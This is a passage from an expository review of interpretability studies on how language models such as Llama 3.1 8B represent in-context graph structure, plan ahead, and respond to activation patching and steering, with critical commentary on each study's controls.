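One set of experiments shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model uses a structure, even when the plot is unusually clear. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They repeatedly moved from one word to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and wrote down each word they reached. Llama 3.1 8B read the list without being told about the grid. In another version, the words lay on a ring and the model read random pairs of neighbours.

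For each word, the researchers averaged the activations at its recent occurrences and ran PCA on the averages. With little context, the plot showed no grid. After many hundreds of words, the averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid on the first two components, with neighbouring words next to each other, and ring data produced a ring. These plots show one point per word, so they are more like a map of the places the token-by-token trajectory visits than a plot of the trajectory itself.

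The model's predictions also improved. Their accuracy, measured as the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours of the current word, rose slowly at first and then much faster. The faster rise began later for larger grids.

The structure that matched the model's behaviour sometimes lay outside the leading components. One test used the days of the week, placed on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared on the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

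### Why PCA draws the grid

To measure how well the activations match the grid, Park and colleagues use a quantity called Dirichlet energy. With hᵢ for the average activation of word i, it is

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours

Low energy means that neighbouring words have similar activations. As the context grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions. The timing fits that account, but a single process could also have caused both changes.

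They also prove that low energy leads to such a plot. A coordinate gives each word one number, scaled so that the squares of the numbers sum to one. The coordinate with the lowest energy gives every word the same number. The next lowest, among coordinates perpendicular to the first, varies as gradually as possible between neighbours. On a ring, the next two coordinates after the constant one are a sine and a cosine wave, which together draw a circle. On a square grid, one can run from left to right and the other from top to bottom, which draws the grid.

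Let the rows of a matrix H be the average activations. Its singular value decomposition, H = UΣVᵀ, splits the energy into separate terms:

E(H) = Σ σₖ² E(uₖ)

Here uₖ is the k-th column of U, which gives each word one number. The theorem assumes that H has the lowest possible energy while several of its singular values σₖ stay above fixed, distinct minimums. Without these minimums, all the words could collapse to one point, with zero energy. The sum is smallest when the largest singular values are paired with the lowest-energy coordinates. The constant coordinate comes first, but PCA removes it by centring the data. The first two principal components are therefore the two gradual coordinates used to draw the graph.

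In Llama, the components matched these coordinates closely for the grid and the ring (cosines of 0.93 to 0.95) and less closely for a hexagonal pattern (about 0.75).

The theorem describes what PCA shows when neighbours have similar activations, regardless of why they are similar or whether the model uses the similarity. The same mathematics explains the cosine waves in the PCA of a random walk, where each moment's neighbours are the moments just before and after it.

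It also explains why words in the middle of the grid lie further apart in the plots than words near the edge. The gradual coordinate for a row of four words is proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap would be the widest even if the walk visited every word equally often. Park and colleagues instead attribute the wider spacing to the walk visiting the middle more often.

### Moving a word on the map

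Park and colleagues also tested whether the components affect the model's predictions. They took the activation of the last word in the list and replaced its coordinates on the first two or three components with those of another word, the target. If the model uses these coordinates as a location, it should now predict a neighbour of the target. The table shows how often its most probable next word was a neighbour of the target.

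| Change to the last word's activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| First two components moved to the target | 61% | 57% |
| First three components moved | 77% | 68% |
| No change | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

These components clearly affect the predictions, but Park and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't specify the length of the random vector. The experiment also doesn't establish how the model uses the coordinates. Moving "apple" to the position of "bird" may just make the later layers process the current word as "bird". A model that had only memorised which words follow "bird" would then predict the same neighbours without using a map.

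### Copying earlier word pairs

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that memorising pairs of consecutive words explains both the predictions and the plot. An induction circuit combines two types of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the activation of the token after it. When a word appears again, an induction head finds the tokens that followed it earlier and makes them more probable. If "apple bird" occurred earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so the prediction is always valid.

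Park and colleagues considered memorisation and rejected it, because accuracy rose more slowly than it would if one or two occurrences of a word were enough. This slow rise is evidence against perfect memory, but a copying circuit could also become reliable gradually as the number of examples grows.

Arditi switched off the heads that behaved most like each type and compared the results with switching off 32 other heads at random.

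| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

With the induction heads off, the grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The last row, with the previous-token heads off, is harder to interpret because the model may have failed either from losing the grid or because the induction heads lost the information they use.

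To explain the grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added to it the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA of the original vectors showed no structure, but PCA of the mixed ones showed a clear grid. Mixing makes neighbouring words' vectors similar, so PCA tends to place them near each other. If the random vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, with four neighbours each, have a cosine of 0.4 after mixing, while words far apart still have a cosine of 0.

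Previous-token heads could do this mixing in the model, because the previous word in the walk is always a neighbour. The activations support this idea. For example, the activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words. But real heads transform the information they copy, while Arditi's simulation adds it unchanged. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the text, so it is unclear why the grid appears so late.

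The simulation shows that the grid could be a by-product, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the grid. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model uses the grid by removing the three dimensions that held most of it. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Accuracy was 28% with the top 32 previous-token heads switched off, and 20% with the three dimensions removed as well, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

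This suggests that the dimensions containing the grid contribute to the predictions. However, Ransome's control matched only the number of dimensions removed, not the size of the resulting change in the activations. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of the variance in the activations, while the leading principal components contain a lot. A fairer control would remove other dimensions with as much variance.

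### Using the grid for another task

A model with a general map of the grid should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. When the walk was the beginning of the model's own response, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, the models performed poorly, although their activations reflected the grid's structure at least as well as in the first case.

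In a second task, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. They reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid and generally did worse on larger ones. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, so an inability to learn the rule doesn't fully explain the failures. The grid was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than in the activations for words in the walk.

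Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model mostly does not use the representations outside the walk. They did not intervene on the activations, but their results fit Arditi's explanation well, because copying pairs lets a model continue a walk but not apply a rule that skips a row.

### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama 3.1 8B a mix of stretches from walks on a grid and on a ring. They argue that a copying circuit should treat the two graphs alike, while a model that infers structure should learn the simpler one from less context. They measure complexity by the number of bits needed to list a graph's connections, which is 96 for the grid (24 × 4) and 64 for the ring (16 × 4). The model did learn the ring from less context. But because the ring has fewer connections, a walk of the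 same length repeats each connected pair about 1.5 times as often, which would also help a copying circuit.

When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, PCA showed both shapes, on different components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend, so the two perpendicular planes suggest that the model inferred the structure. But principal components are always perpendicular, so finding perpendicular planes is not evidence of this. A better test would mix random vectors according to both graphs, as Arditi did for one, and check whether the two shapes still separate. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' numerical measure also gives little support. Lower values mean a better match to the graph, but the measure rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, a change within the margin of error.

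Their interventions provide more direct evidence. They paired a grid walk with a ring walk that ended on the same word and measured how strongly the model preferred the grid's neighbours over the ring's:

preference = average score of the grid's neighbours − average score of the ring's neighbours

They then replaced the last token's activation in the ring run with the one from the grid run. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the preference stayed as it was in the ring run and 1 means it became the same as in the grid run. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

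Replacing the last token's activation near the top of the network replaces most of the prediction, so the last figure is less impressive than it looks. The results at earlier layers are better evidence of where the information forms.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that patching at late layers shifted predictions towards grid neighbours whose connection to the last word had not occurred in the ring walk, which they take as evidence against simple copying. But the replacement activation came from a 1,400-token grid walk that had probably included those connections, so the patch may have carried over a prediction copied from that walk. A stronger test would leave one connection out of both walks. A model that had inferred the grid might still predict the missing neighbour, which it could not do by only copying pairs.

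To steer the model, Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation after ring walks from the average after grid walks and added multiples of the difference to the last token's activation in new ring walks. Adding the difference at its natural size moved the model's preference 9% of the way towards the grid, and adding five times that amount moved it 45%. A random vector of the same length moved it 2% at the higher strength. A vector computed from shuffled labels also had almost no effect, but shuffling makes the two averages nearly equal, so their difference should be short. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe matching the length only for the random vector, so the shuffled vector may have been too short to be an informative control.

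Steering with one vector works across many walks, which suggests that the model has some general signal for the type of graph. The vector had much less effect on connections that the ring walk had not included. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structural inference operate together. The evidence for copying is strong, but the evidence for inference is weaker because a record of observed pairs could explain most of it.

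### Steering a chain of thought back to a typical path

The grid experiments test how changing one activation affects the next word. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a whole chain of thought. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps and recorded the final-layer activation just before each step label. Late in the chain, features of the path formed by these activations predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps alone.

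They reduced the activations to 128 principal components and averaged the correct solutions at each step to get an "ideal trajectory". For a new problem, they measured the distance from the current state z to the ideal state μ at step j:

δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

If this distance or its running total across steps exceeded a threshold, they moved the activation towards the ideal state along the 32 leading components.

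Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on the 171 problems that took six steps (13 more correct answers) and from 67.7% to 75.4% on the 65 that took seven (5 more). It hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

The gain shows that the steering can help on longer problems, but not that it helps because of the ideal trajectory. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with random movements of the same size, or with movements towards the average of incorrect solutions. The ideal trajectory also comes from the final layer, where a change can affect the rest of the solution only through the next token. For example, the steering may have made the model write another step when it would otherwise have stopped too early.

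Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between activations before the final answer and activations before a step. Adding this vector shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the reasoning longer. Moderate steering changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while strong steering made the model repeat itself. The vector therefore influences when the model finishes, but it may not represent whether the reasoning is correct.

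### Planning a word and preparing for it

Interventions can also test whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a later word from the activations is not enough. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in this way requires no plan. They set two conditions for an internal representation to qualify as a plan:

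- It causes the model to write a particular word or idea later on (forward planning).
- It causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the word that will follow the article. They used transcoders, separate networks that approximate each feed-forward layer with a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. In Qwen3 14B, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an".

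Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, whereas multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features worked partly through later features that favour "a" or "an". This meets both conditions, but only over a distance of one word.

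Rhyming couplets require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger Qwen3 models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead. Without this change, they rhymed successfully about 60% of the time.

The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely. The researchers found better signs of preparation in a small minority of couplets, where a feature for a word such as "night" became active shortly before a phrase like "in the night".

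Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive. In *What's the plan?*, they report both forward and backward planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Part of their disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen may come from how each group defines backward planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues count any use of the planned word's representation in generating the words before it, while Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to suit the planned one.

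The same distinction applies to longer texts, such as the stories that Jung and colleagues steered. To test for preparation in such texts, researchers could steer towards a specific event, such as a quarrel, stop each story just before the event and remove the steering. If the model had prepared for the quarrel, unsteered continuations of these stories should include a quarrel more often than continuations of the original stories.
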